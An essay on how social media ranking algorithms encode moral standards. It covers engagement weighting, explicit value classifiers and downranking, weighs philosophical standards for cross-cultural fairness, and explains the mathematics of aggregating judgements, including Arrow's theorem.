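# Choosing the moral standard for global ranking algorithms, and whose values it encodes

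## How a ranking algorithm comes to hold a moral standard

A ranking algorithm is a program that scores items and puts them in order for a user. Social media platforms use them to build the feed, the ordered list of posts a user sees on opening the app. Netflix uses them for films and Spotify for songs. Engineers call these programs recommender systems when they also select the items. The order matters because users don't read everything. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking its feed, users missed 70% of the posts in it.

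Every ranking algorithm needs a rule for what to show first. The rule may favour posts that draw comments, new posts, or posts that a panel of citizens approves of, but it always treats some content as better to show than other content. That rule, whether written down or only implied, is the ranking's moral standard. A handful of companies apply such rules to billions of people, in countries that disagree about religion, politics and what counts as an insult. Choosing the rule is therefore a political and ethical decision as well as a technical one, and it is often unclear who made it.

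### From candidate posts to a feed

Most large platforms build a feed in roughly the same way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors include people who worked at Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, describes the common design. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's policies. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower model scores each candidate for the particular user. The program sorts the candidates by score and often makes a last pass so that one topic or author does not fill the screen.

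The scores are based on the model's estimates of how likely the user is to like, comment on, share or otherwise engage with each candidate post. These actions, whether recorded or predicted, are called engagement signals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reduces the prediction to the question of how similar users engaged with similar posts. The model answers this mostly from records of past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves a record covering more than half a million videos.

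The program then turns the predictions into a single number:

score = (weight₁ × predicted signal₁) + (weight₂ × predicted signal₂) + …

A weight is a number that determines how much one signal counts. The predictions come from the data, but people usually set the weights.

In an invented example, a model predicts how one user will respond to two posts. Post A is an insulting joke, with a 0.10 chance of a comment and a 0.20 chance of a like. Post B is a neighbour's appeal for help, with a 0.02 chance of a comment and a 0.30 chance of a like.

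| | Chance of a comment | Chance of a like | Score if a comment is worth 30 and a like 1 | Score if both are worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A, insulting joke | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.30 |
| Post B, appeal for help | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.32 |

The joke ranks well above the appeal under the heavy comment weight, but slightly below it when the weights are equal. The two posts tie when a comment is worth 1.25 likes, and the joke ranks first at any higher ratio. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles both scores and doesn't change the order. The probabilities in this example are high, since users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them. But a ratio of 30 to 1 is realistic. Facebook once gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like.

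X, formerly Twitter, describes its main feed in the same terms, as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities. On 13 August 2026 the company published its working weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. An unsigned walkthrough of the code, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for reporting the post to the platform. These weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of past actions, so the people who soon divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes were wrong. If the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a user will report a post, the post loses 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% chance of a like. Part of a weight's size compensates for the rarity of the action, so nobody can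 infer a platform's morals from its weights alone.

The weights also change between releases. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, tracks each release of the code and counts four changes since August to the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested", which went from −43.2 to −55.72. The penalty has still become less harsh relative to a like, because the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. Measured in likes, the penalty fell from about 86 to about 79.

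### Engagement as a standard

Bernstein, Christin and colleagues argue in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that a feed of this kind is not neutral, even though nobody at the company picks the posts by hand. They define values as beliefs about desirable end states, and say a feed algorithm encodes such beliefs whenever it treats some content or behaviour as good. In current feeds, they argue, the values are mostly personal agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Likes and replies serve as proxies for the user's good experience. Platforms also favour these values when they test changes to the algorithm. Before making a change, they try it on some users and look chiefly at how many people open the app each day or month, and how often. Platforms track effects on a neighbourhood or an election only through secondary measures, if at all.

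The argument's claim that any ranking favours something is safe. It holds even for the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and so gives an advantage to people who post often. The claim that engagement ranking favours enjoyment and stimulation in particular is riskier. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) make much the same claim in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, naming enjoyment and novelty. It is plausible, but it depends on what people engage with, which has to be measured.

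The natural objection is that the platform imposes nothing, because the feed only follows what users choose to click, watch and answer. Narayanan found this attitude widespread among engineers and calls it the belief that the algorithm knows best. He imagines an engineer responding to a proposal to rank work-related posts higher during office hours. The engineer answers that if people wanted this, the data would already show it, and that if they would rather goof off at work, the company has no business stopping them.

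There is a good deal to be said for the engineer. A company that overrides people's choices owes them a reason, and respect for autonomy is a serious moral principle. Deference to engagement can also help people whom a more high-minded editor would overlook. Bernstein and colleagues bring in the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that marginalized groups lack equal access to the general public debate and need forums of their own, and they grant that a feed which connects like-minded people may be just what such groups want. (They add that it also makes those groups easier to harass.)

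The two posts above show why the objection fails as a defence of neutrality, though. The user and the predicted behaviour are the same in both columns, yet the order flips. Behaviour alone does not produce a ranking, because somebody has to decide how many likes a comment is worth, and the user's clicks do not determine that number.

Behaviour is also not a very good guide to what people want. Stray and colleagues list reasons why what people do differs from what they want, including cognitive biases, missing information and lowered expectations. Bernstein and colleagues cite a case from the United States, where people value positive emotions and mostly post positive things, but are influenced more by posts full of anger, fear or disgust. Asking people directly helps somewhat, although survey respondents tend to give answers that make them look good.

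The choice also affects people who did not make it. A user who enjoys a false story about an election has no complaint about the feed. If the story does damage, it harms voters in general, including those who never saw it. The platform's usual experiment compares users who get a change with users who do not, so it cannot detect harm that affects both groups alike.

### Making the standard explicit

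An explicit standard has a named value, a classifier that detects it, and a weight. The classifier is a model, today often a large language model, that scores posts for traits such as caring or insult. The ranking algorithm adds this score to the same sum as the likes and comments.

Suppose a platform decides that its feed should show fewer insults. That same goal can produce different rankings, depending on how much weight insult gets and how it is defined. The platform's classifier rates posts for insult from 0 to 1 and gives the joke 0.8 and the appeal 0. If insult has a weight of −3 and comments are still worth 30, the joke drops from 3.2 to 0.8, below the appeal, which scores 0.9. With a weight of −2, the joke scores 1.6 and stays on top. If the definition of "insult" exempted banter among friends, the classifier might give the joke only 0.3, and it would stay first at 2.3 even with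 the −3 weight.

Designing a ranking algorithm involves three moral choices: which values to count, how to define each one, and how to trade them off against one another and against engagement.

The 2024 published version of the paper by Stray and colleagues gives the fullest catalogue of values to count, with 32 entries under six themes.

| Theme | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 | control over the feed, autonomy |
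| Well-being | 11 | mental health, belonging, care, entertainment |
| Legal and human rights | 7 | privacy, free expression, fairness |
| Public discourse | 5 | accuracy, diversity, tolerance |
| Safety | 1 | safety and security |
| Societal values | 5 | tradition, duty, environmental sustainability |

The team merged four earlier lists, including one from a large BBC study of its users, and then took the result to a workshop of about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society, almost all based in the United States. The team anticipated this imbalance and added material from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophical traditions that stress the bonds among people. They do not offer the list as universal, and using it that way would be a mistake. The 2022 version had no separate theme for societal values. Values such as tradition might have come first at a workshop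 in Jakarta or Lagos, but according to that version they had not come up as especially relevant to online platforms, and their importance varies considerably between cultures.

Much of a ranking algorithm's moral content lies in its definitions. Bernstein and colleagues recommend borrowing these from social science, where researchers have spent decades refining scales for things like hostility and trust. They suggest picking an established measure, translating it into instructions for a model, checking the model's ratings against those of human annotators, and adding the ratings to the ranking. One of their examples asks a language model to grade a message's support for partisan violence from 1 to 3. A message gets 1 if it contains no support for violence, no partisan name-calling and no exaggeration. It gets 2 if it has name-calling or exaggeration but no support for violence, and 3 if it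 has all of them. Although experts built this scale carefully, it omits an important case. A calm, polite endorsement of violence fits none of the three grades, so the model has to assign one that doesn't fit.

Simpler measures have similar problems. Time spent on an article, when used as a proxy for satisfaction, will overstate how satisfied older people are if they read more slowly.

Values on the list can conflict, as free expression and safety do, and giving one more weight reduces the influence of the rest. Stray and colleagues describe how companies tend to handle this trade-off, using the example of a news service that wants more political diversity. The team builds a measure of diversity, adds it to the ranking and tests it. If engagement falls, staff negotiate over whether the gain in diversity is worth the loss. If the change survives, they may limit how far later changes can erode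 it. An explicit standard doesn't make these decisions easier, but it does let other people see and challenge them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go further and let users set the weights for 19 values themselves.

### Ranking and removal

Public argument about platforms has mostly been about removal, a yes-or-no decision about a single post, normally made under a published rule. Ranking determines how prominent every post is, including the vast majority that break no rule. A ban on false news, for example, doesn't settle which true stories should come first.

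Downranking lies between them. It leaves a post up but places it lower in the feed, so fewer people see it. Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network and cut the chance that each user would see it. A 10% cut barely changed the post's reach, but a 20% cut reduced it tenfold, because the post no longer travelled far enough for strangers to pass it on. He warns against relying on the exact figures, which come from a simplified model, but small cuts can have large effects on anything that spreads from person to person.

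Downranking is also hard to notice. The post is still there, followers can still find it, and reach varies so much anyway that its author cannot tell a penalty from bad luck. Users call the suspected practice shadowbanning. In August 2026 X began testing a tool that shows people whether it has happened to them, according to Bell (2026), in *X is testing a tool that will let users see…*

In practice the two acts overlap. X has a visibility system, separate from its ranking, that can let a post through, put it behind a warning screen or drop it. JOPR found that this system applies stricter checks when the user does not follow the author. The same post can therefore reach the author's followers but be dropped from other users' feeds, which amounts to removal for those users.

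### Who can choose, and for whom

Engineers are closest to the decision because they pick the signals and build the classifiers. Product teams typically choose the measures of success. Executives decide which losses of engagement the company will accept. Bernstein and colleagues ask whether a single chief executive should have that much control over public discourse. Governments can also require or forbid particular ranking rules. For example, X's published code contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that keeps certain posts out of recommendations, and a comment in the code quotes the relevant statute.

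Members of the public can take part through surveys, juries or assemblies. In a small precedent outside social media, people affected by a food-donation scheme helped define the ranking that matched surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Individual users can also choose, if the platform gives them controls or allows middleware, which is third-party software that ranks or filters the platform's content for users who select it. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets users subscribe to different feed algorithms.

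National media have long faced a version of this problem. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance and public service value, which is a very explicit moral standard. But an editor at a national newspaper works mainly within one legal system, for readers who share many cultural references and can complain together about the same front page. Users of a global personalized feed live under many legal systems and have no common front page.

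Definitions also transfer poorly between countries. The project behind the partisan-violence scale also measures opposition to bipartisanship, which makes sense in the United States but little in a country whose parliament has one party or ten.

Even a plain engagement formula can rank the same posts differently in different countries. In the example of the two posts, a comment is worth 30 and a like is worth 1. If people in another country like posts just as often but comment a thirtieth as much, the joke scores 0.30 and the appeal 0.32, so their order is reversed even though the company uses the same weights in both countries. The company could set separate weights for each country, but posts cross borders, most countries contain people who disagree with the majority, and somebody would still have to decide who speaks for each country.

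## Philosophical arguments about which standard is fair across cultures

Suppose an artist posts a cartoon that mocks a religious figure. Her country allows such mockery and is used to it, but the cartoon hurts a minority of believers there. In a second country, where nobody follows the artist, most people revere the figure, though a small secular minority would enjoy the joke. The platform's model predicts that a typical user in the second country has an 8% chance of commenting on the cartoon, including a 7% chance of leaving an angry comment, and a 1% chance of liking it. If a comment is worth 30 points and a like is worth 1, the cartoon scores 2.41. A cousin's wedding photos, with a 2% chance of a comment and a 15% chance of a like, score 0.75. The feed shows the cartoon first, mainly because of the predicted angry comments.

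Philosophers and lawyers have proposed five kinds of standard that might do better. One is a universal standard, usually human rights law. Another is a core of principles that people with rival moral views can all endorse. The others are a separate standard for each country or community, each user's own choice, and whatever standard a fair procedure produces. Most serious proposals combine several.

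### Moral disagreement and relativism

Surveys can test whether cultures disagree about such a cartoon, but they cannot establish that no culture is right about it. People often infer the second claim from the first, yet disagreement does not rule out a right answer. People once disagreed about the age of the Earth, which had a right answer even then. The claim that no culture is right is a form of metaethical relativism, the view that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to the standards of some culture or person, and that no set of standards is more correct than another.

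Moral agreement across cultures, like disagreement, does not show which standard is right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) points out that studying what people already believe is not enough to work out what they ought to do, since their beliefs could be mistaken. Many societies have accepted serious injustices.

Four of the five answers do not require relativism. Defenders of human rights law intend it to apply everywhere. Defenders of user choice appeal to autonomy, which they also value everywhere. A shared core and a fair procedure are responses to disagreement, and people would need them even if one moral view were correct. Drawing on the American political philosopher John Rawls, Gabriel argues that someone who had found the true morality would still have no reliable way to convince everybody else by evidence and argument, so building it into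 a powerful technology would mean imposing it.

Only the case for separate standards has a version that depends on relativism. In that version, whatever a community believes about the cartoon is right for that community because the community believes it. Relativism supports even that version poorly, because "platforms ought to respect every culture's standard" is itself a moral rule for all cultures. A consistent relativist also cannot condemn a culture for exporting its values, except by the standards of some other culture.

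### Human rights law as the universal standard

In 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, proposed that platforms build human rights law into their rules. The main text is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Under its Article 19, a restriction on speech must follow a precise and public rule, serve a permitted purpose, and be the least restrictive way of serving it. Susan Benesch lists five permitted purposes in *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020): national security, public order, public health, morals, and the rights and reputations of others. Article 20 requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and any advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement.

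*The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (douek, 2021) sets out the case for Kaye's proposal before criticizing it. States and their lawyers have worked on international human rights law for decades, so it has a better claim to worldwide consent than any rules a company could write. It also gives companies a respectable reason to resist governments. When Thailand ordered Facebook to block a group of a million members that criticized the king, Facebook blocked it there but cited human rights law when it announced that it would challenge the order. The alternatives also look worse, because one country's law would be a poor standard for the rest of the world.

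For the cartoon, this standard mostly favours the artist. In 2011 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that blasphemy laws are incompatible with it unless the speech they prohibit amounts to incitement under Article 20. So the platform should leave the cartoon up in both countries. Believers in the second country could complain that a supposedly universal law had overruled them on the matter they care about most. They could add that their government may never have fully accepted that law, since a significant number of states have entered reservations to the treaty provisions on expression.

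The law is also less settled than this suggests. Amal Clooney and Philippa Webb, whom douek cites, found that international bodies have applied the treaties inconsistently to insults. The Cato Institute's *International Law Hate Speech Online* notes that Article 20 requires governments to ban hate speech, which American courts forbid the American government to do. Regional laws also conflict. The European Union's top court has allowed, and in some cases may require, automatic filters that block posts at upload, but the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech.

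Some disagreement exists in every legal system. douek's more damaging point is that human rights law fails to guide platforms in hard cases, where they most need it. Facebook shouldn't need a treaty to know that incitement to genocide is wrong. In hard cases, several answers are compatible with human rights, and a company lawyer can usually find one that matches what the company already wanted to do. The company then gains legitimacy by citing the law, even though the law hasn't constrained it.

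Brenda Dvoskin worries about who gains authority when this happens. Her main example in *Expert Governance of Online Speech* (2023) resembles the cartoon case. Facebook had removed a Dutch video of two adults in blackface as Zwarte Piet, the companion of Saint Nicholas. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of the company's decisions, held in 2021 that international law would not let a state impose a general ban on blackface, but that Facebook had met its human rights responsibilities by imposing one. The Board's reasoning depended on whether blackface causes "objective harm" or only "subjective offense", and it relied on expert reports as evidence of harm. Dvoskin objects that this makes a political choice look like a deduction from law. If experts can find the public's interests in human rights law, nobody needs to ask the public. A ruling on the cartoon would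 probably depend on the same distinction, which the believers and the artist would draw differently.

States also wrote international human rights law for states. Benesch observes that profit is not a permitted reason for restricting speech, so a company cannot apply the covenant without adapting it. Under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not binding, and Dvoskin argues that their text does not support the popular reading that companies must align their content rules with international law. Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, replies that the law has developed beyond its origins and is now a relevant framework for relations between individuals and businesses. That is a fair answer to the objection that the law was written for states, but it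 does not reduce the discretion that worries douek.

A more basic difficulty for ranking is that this body of law mostly concerns restricting speech. Gabriel notes that negative rights, such as the right not to suffer violence, rule out certain actions but give no guidance on what to prioritize. Positive rights, such as a right to education, would give more guidance but have less support worldwide. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar makes a similar complaint about theories of free speech. A platform could fully respect everyone's freedom from interference and still have a practically infinite choice of feeds.

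Treating a low position as a restriction doesn't help much, because in a feed with 500 candidates the company would have to justify 499 placements under Article 19. If a low position is not a restriction, the law protects the cartoon from removal but allows the company to rank it second or four-hundredth. Human rights law is more useful on procedure. Douek thinks the duties to publish rules, give reasons and correct mistakes are the easiest part to apply to companies, though no platform could give every decision an individual hearing.

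### A core that rival views can each endorse

Rawls asked how people with different religions and philosophies could live under common principles without one group imposing its own. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group has its own reasons for supporting the same principles on a limited subject. For example, a Catholic and an atheist may both oppose torture but disagree about why it is wrong.

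Gabriel argues that the central task for AI is to find principles that people widely regard as fair, and that it is a mistake to look for the true moral theory and program it into machines. He considers human rights the most obvious candidate, because writers have justified them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. The authority of human rights would then come from people's endorsement as well as from treaties.

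He is cautious about whether a consensus exists yet. He draws on a 2019 review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed on what those words meant. Private companies had produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that such a consensus needs deep and inclusive discussion to have real value, partly because the people affected have a right to be heard and partly because nobody has a monopoly on the truth.

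Even a thin core can change a ranking. The artist and the believers could both accept that a feed should not promote a post because it enrages people. If the platform stops counting angry comments, the cartoon's score in the second country falls from 2.41 to 0.31, well below the wedding photos. The artist might object that satire is supposed to make people angry, and the believers that the rule treats the cartoon like any other annoying post, when in their view mocking the sacred is wrong even if nobody minds. The shared core cannot settle either objection, because it covers only what both sides accept.

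Lazar tries to give such a core more content. He imagines a central authority that designs a community's language, watches how people use it and updates it at will. Telling this authority not to interfere would be pointless, because every version of the language makes some kinds of communication easier and others harder. He thinks platforms are in basically this position, so they need an account of what good communication is for, as well as limits on censorship. Because posting is so easy, attention is the scarce resource, and he treats its distribution among moral equals as a question of justice. He calls the resulting ideal communicative justice.

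His theory starts from people's interests in communication. Some are valuable in themselves, such as being acknowledged and taking part in a real conversation as an equal. Others help people gain knowledge, act together, find a community or be entertained. The most important collective interest is what he calls civic robustness, which a society has to the extent that people subject to power can form a public, hold the powerful to account and create the conditions for acting together. As far as possible, he chooses interests whose fulfilment benefits people whatever their politics or religion.

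Lazar then asks who should get attention. For speakers, he adapts Rawls's principle for jobs. The size of a speaker's audience may depend on talent and effort but not on morally irrelevant traits, and nobody has a right to popularity. For audiences, he gives priority to people in oppressed or marginalized groups, so that their position in society doesn't leave their communicative interests worse served. When these two aims conflict, he would trade them off rather than always put speakers first. He also considers who bears the burdens, since a platform that leaves people to block their own abusers makes victims responsible for policing abuse.

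On this account, the cartoon might deserve different treatment in the two countries. In the artist's country the believers are a minority. If they are also disadvantaged, a steady run of mocking posts could drive them out of public debate, even though each post alone does little. Lazar compares this to a thousand people each pouring a litre of water into a tank where a man will drown once there are more than 700 litres. He would have the platform reduce the reach of such posts and generally not punish their authors, because it is the platform that combines small contributions into a serious harm. In the second country, members of the secular minority may struggle to find one another, which is a reason to let the cartoon reach them.

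This theory is more useful for ranking than human rights law because it covers what to promote, but it is also more controversial. The believers in the second country may be a majority at home and still feel humiliated by the media of richer countries, and they would reject being called a privileged group. Lazar concedes that people will dispute what counts as manipulation or deception, and he relies on democratic authority to settle these disputes.

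### A separate standard for each country or community

Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu, whom douek quotes, wrote in 2006 that there was "very little to say in favor of a single global rule" for internet speech. They thought the differences between democracies reflected real differences of history, culture and taste, and were worth keeping. douek partly agrees, and regards the platforms' failure to adjust to local contexts as one of the most naive assumptions of their early years. The moral argument that people should live under rules they helped make also supports local standards, and it doesn't depend on relativism.

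If the platform follows the standard of the viewer's country, the cartoon stays prominent in the artist's country and is ranked lower or removed in the second country. The artist keeps her audience at home, and most believers in the second country are content. But the secular minority there misses a cartoon it would have liked, and believers in the artist's country get no protection. Following the standard of the artist's country would instead show everyone the cartoon.

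Gabriel gives three reasons why local principles are not enough. First, some local practices are oppressive, and governing a territory does not give someone the right to decide how a technology treats the people in it. Second, decent groups with different moral outlooks come into conflict, which local agreements can fail to resolve. Third, global technologies are hard to divide up. Engineers can localize parts of the internet, but its common design still affects everyone.

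Defenders can answer by proposing a minimum set of basic rights that applies everywhere and leaving the rest to local choice. Douek points to a similar arrangement in regional human rights courts, which interpret shared rights in light of regional circumstances and learn from each other. This approach is sensible, but the two sides would still have to decide whether the minimum includes access to religious satire, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

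Setting standards by community instead of by country would let the believers in the artist's country have their own standard. But it would require the platform to know or guess each user's religion, which is dangerous information in some places. It would also leave unclear which standard should apply to the feed of a secular child of a religious family, who belongs to two communities.

### Each user's own choice

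The easiest way to avoid choosing between the artist and the believers is to let each person decide, so that people who want satire get the cartoon and everyone else sees the wedding photos. Natali Helberger (2019) gives the best democratic argument for this in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*. In the liberal theory of democracy, citizens mainly need to know enough to vote, and what else they read is their own business, so a preference for cat videos and celebrity news could be perfectly fine. But a feed that guesses people's interests without letting them see or change the settings is suspect under this theory. Persuasion's *Attention Is Power* likewise defends a "freedom of attention", and argues that freedom of speech can't survive without it.

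Helberger's larger point is that other theories of democracy would justify different recommendations. She discusses liberal, participatory and deliberative theory in detail and critical theory more briefly. The last column of the table applies each theory to the cartoon.

| Theory of democracy | What the recommender should do | Possible treatment of the cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Follow users' own interests and let them adjust the settings | Recommend it to people who want satire |
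| Participatory | Represent all significant groups fairly and draw people into public life | Show it with background on the dispute and posts by believers |
| Deliberative | Show each user views that challenge their own | Show believers a case for satire, and show the artist's fans the believers' reply |
| Critical | Give marginalized voices extra prominence, even when they are uncivil | Raise it if the artist's group is marginalized, lower it if the believers are |

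*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues for another theory, agonism, which research on news recommenders has mostly ignored. Agonists see political conflict as lasting, whereas liberal and deliberative theorists concentrate on resolving it rationally. An agonistic feed might therefore show the cartoon and the protests against it without trying to reconcile the two sides.

A company that promises to "support democracy" has therefore not said what it will put first. These theories are also hard to apply across borders, because Helberger wrote about news media serving a democratic public, whose members can vote on the same laws. The artist and the believers in the second country do not share such a public, and one of their countries may not be a democracy.

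Lazar, the sharpest critic of user choice, argues that platforms partly shape people's preferences, which makes those preferences a weak basis for judging the platforms. More importantly, he argues that ranking has collective effects that no user can choose, such as whether a majority comes to despise a minority. He is therefore sceptical of middleware. In the cartoon case, believers in the artist's country can hide the cartoon from their own feeds, but they still live among people who see many like it.

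The objection shows that user choice isn't sufficient, but not that somebody else would choose better. A believer or a satirist may reasonably trust a company or a government even less than they trust other users. Lazar himself thinks language models could help, because people could tell them what they want to see and why they disliked something, instead of having this inferred from their clicks. Somebody would still have to choose the default feed for users who never change the settings.

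### Whatever a fair procedure decides

Lazar imagines an advanced AI that governs all public communication, serves people's interests, shares the benefits fairly and protects everyone's rights. He thinks we would still have to ask what gives it the right to rule. The same question applies to a company with a good moral theory. Reasonable people disagree about the cartoon, and further analysis won't make them all agree, so it matters a great deal who decides.

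Some fair procedures are hypothetical. Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel suggests that people choosing rules for AI behind the veil would want safety and some human control, and might oppose large gaps between those who benefit and those who lose out. In the case of the cartoon, they would have to consider that they might be the artist, a believer in either country, or a secular teenager in the second country. They might keep the cartoon easy to find but stop recommending it to strangers who are likely to be hurt by it. But nobody actually agreed to this, and another philosopher could run the same thought experiment and reach a different result, for example by giving more weight to the teenager, who may not know what to search for.

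Real procedures, such as votes and citizens' assemblies, produce an actual decision. Gabriel notes that voting can treat people as equals and can make a decision binding, which a good argument alone cannot do. But the choice of electorate may settle the result before anyone votes. If the second country has 200 million users and the artist's country has 10 million, the second country will almost certainly win a vote of all users. Giving each country one vote produces a tie. Voting and averaging rules also have mathematical problems, and a fair vote can still approve something oppressive.

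Lazar gives only a little weight to the argument, sometimes made by platforms, that users agreed to the rules by signing up. A person who leaves a dominant network loses access to it without creating an alternative, and the harms also reach people who never joined. Democratic governments are a better source of authority, but their rules can affect people outside their borders. When the European Union regulates platforms, companies may change their practices worldwide, and most of the people affected have no vote in Europe. States are also among the powers that public debate is supposed to check. Lazar would have democratic governments set a broad mandate and stay well away from day-to-day decisions about content.

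Lazar doubts that platforms can fix this by consulting their users. Most people don't want to spend much time governing a social network, and a company that controls both the agenda and the implementation may produce what he calls "participation theater". These problems are a reason to look closely at who sets the question and who has to follow the result, but they don't justify leaving the decision with the company, which also lacks a mandate. Because somebody has to run the feed, Lazar allows that a company making a serious attempt at communicative justice can have provisional authority until something better exists.

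The losers can always complain about the outcome. A fair procedure also lets them complain about whether they were counted, were given reasons and will be able to try again. That may not comfort the believers much if they think the matter was never open to a vote.

### Whether a ranking can be neutral

All five answers involve a moral choice. Whether any ranking can avoid making one depends on what "neutral" means.

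A ranking can be neutral, in the sense of giving no post an advantage, only if there is a natural level of attention to compare each post's reach with. Lazar doubts that anyone can define one. Even a noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies the notices on it, compared with having no noticeboard. The cartoon's reach in the second country could be too high if the baseline is a feed of followed accounts, and too low if the baseline is a feed that shows everyone the most discussed post in the world.

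A ranking can be neutral in the narrower sense of ignoring what posts contain, as a chronological feed does. Lazar grants that this has a real moral advantage, because the company avoids placing itself above people by judging which posts are good for them. A chronological feed would also keep the cartoon out of the second country, because nobody there follows the artist. That would suit the believers but not the secular minority. Lazar also objects that a chronological feed leaves users to do the tedious work of filtering and gives up the chance to help people with a common cause find each other. The company still has to make value judgements about every other feature, such as whether users can repost a cartoon with one tap.

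Some platforms have tried to avoid controversy by keeping away from politics. Bernstein and colleagues noted in 2023 that TikTok wanted to be "the last happy corner of the internet" and that Meta did not aim to amplify political content on Threads. To apply such a policy to the cartoon, the company must decide whether mocking a religious figure is political. The artist may well say it is, while the believers may call it plain abuse. Whatever the company decides, demoting political content favours people who are satisfied with the status quo.

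In the most promising sense of neutrality, a rule is neutral if the company can justify it to everyone without assuming that one religion or way of life is better than another. The rule against rewarding angry comments comes fairly close. Lazar recommends aiming for this kind of neutrality while accepting that no platform will fully achieve it. For example, people with very different beliefs can agree that a feed should discourage abuse, but someone still has to define abuse and decide whether the cartoon qualifies.

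## The mathematics of combining many people's moral judgements into one ranking

A platform that tries to avoid taking sides by using everyone's values needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one score or order. Suppose its users honestly rate how much each post deserves to be seen, from 0 to 10. Different sensible rules can still produce different results from the same ratings.

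### Three groups and three posts

In an invented example, the users belong to three groups, and everyone within a group gives the same ratings.

| | Large group (60% of users) | Middle group (30%) | Small group (10%) | Mean over users | Mean over groups | Lowest group rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 9 | 2 | 1 | **6.1** | 4 | 1 |
| Post B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | **6** |
| Post C | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5.9 | **6.33** | 4 |

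The mean over users is the utilitarian choice. Every person counts equally, and a large gain for some can make up for a loss to others. Post A wins because the large group loves it, although the other 40% of users would rather not see it. But if the large group gave A 8.8 instead of 9, A's mean would fall to 5.98 and B would come first.

The mean over groups gives each community equal weight, just as the United Nations General Assembly gives each country one vote. It ranks post C first, even though the large group likes C least. Each member of the small group has six times as much influence as each member of the large one.

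Ranking by the lowest group rating puts B first. This rule fits the view that nobody should have to put up with a feed they hate so that others can have one they love. It resembles Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off, though Rawls meant this for a society's basic institutions. The rule does not count how much everyone else would gain, so B would still win if the large and middle groups both gave A a 10.

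If the groups are countries, counting by person favours the largest one, as in the vote on the cartoon, and counting by country makes the result depend on borders. Suppose the large country splits into two, each with 30% of the users and the same opinions as before. The means over countries are now 5.25 for A, 6 for B and 5.75 for C, so B replaces C at the top. Religions and political camps don't have official borders, so a platform that averages over them has to define the groups itself. Treating every user as a separate group doesn't help the lowest-rating rule either, because with millions of users, almost every post will get a 0 from somebody and tie for last place.

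### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

A platform could avoid numbers altogether, ask people only which posts they prefer, and let the majority decide each pair. In the example above this always gives the large group's order. When no group has a majority, there may be no order at all, as with these three voters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | satire | prayer | news report |
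| Voter 2 | prayer | news report | satire |
| Voter 3 | news report | satire | prayer |

The satire beats the prayer, the prayer beats the news report, and the news report beats the satire, each by two votes to one. Whichever post the feed puts first, two of the three voters would prefer a particular other post there.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Arrow's theorem is that, when there are at least three posts, no rule can turn every possible set of personal rankings into one consistent order and also meet three conditions. The first is that if everybody ranks one post above another, the collective order does too. The second is that the order of two posts depends only on how people rank those two. The third is that no single person's ranking always prevails.

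Many practical rules break the condition about third posts. Suppose a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. In the cycle every post gets 3 points, so the satire and the prayer tie. If the news report is then deleted, the satire beats the prayer by two votes to one, though no voter has changed their mind about either. A feed draws new candidate posts whenever a user opens the app, so this could happen constantly. A platform might reasonably accept this. Arrow's theorem shows that no rule is safe from the problem, but not how often real users' rankings cause it.

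Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of people's preferences. Ratings can avoid its result because they also show how strongly people feel. Ranking options by their mean rating meets all of Arrow's other conditions. It can't produce a cycle, and an option's mean doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of other options. But this requires a 9 from one person to mean the same as a 9 from another. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds when ratings show strength of preference, unless the rule can also compare those ratings between people.

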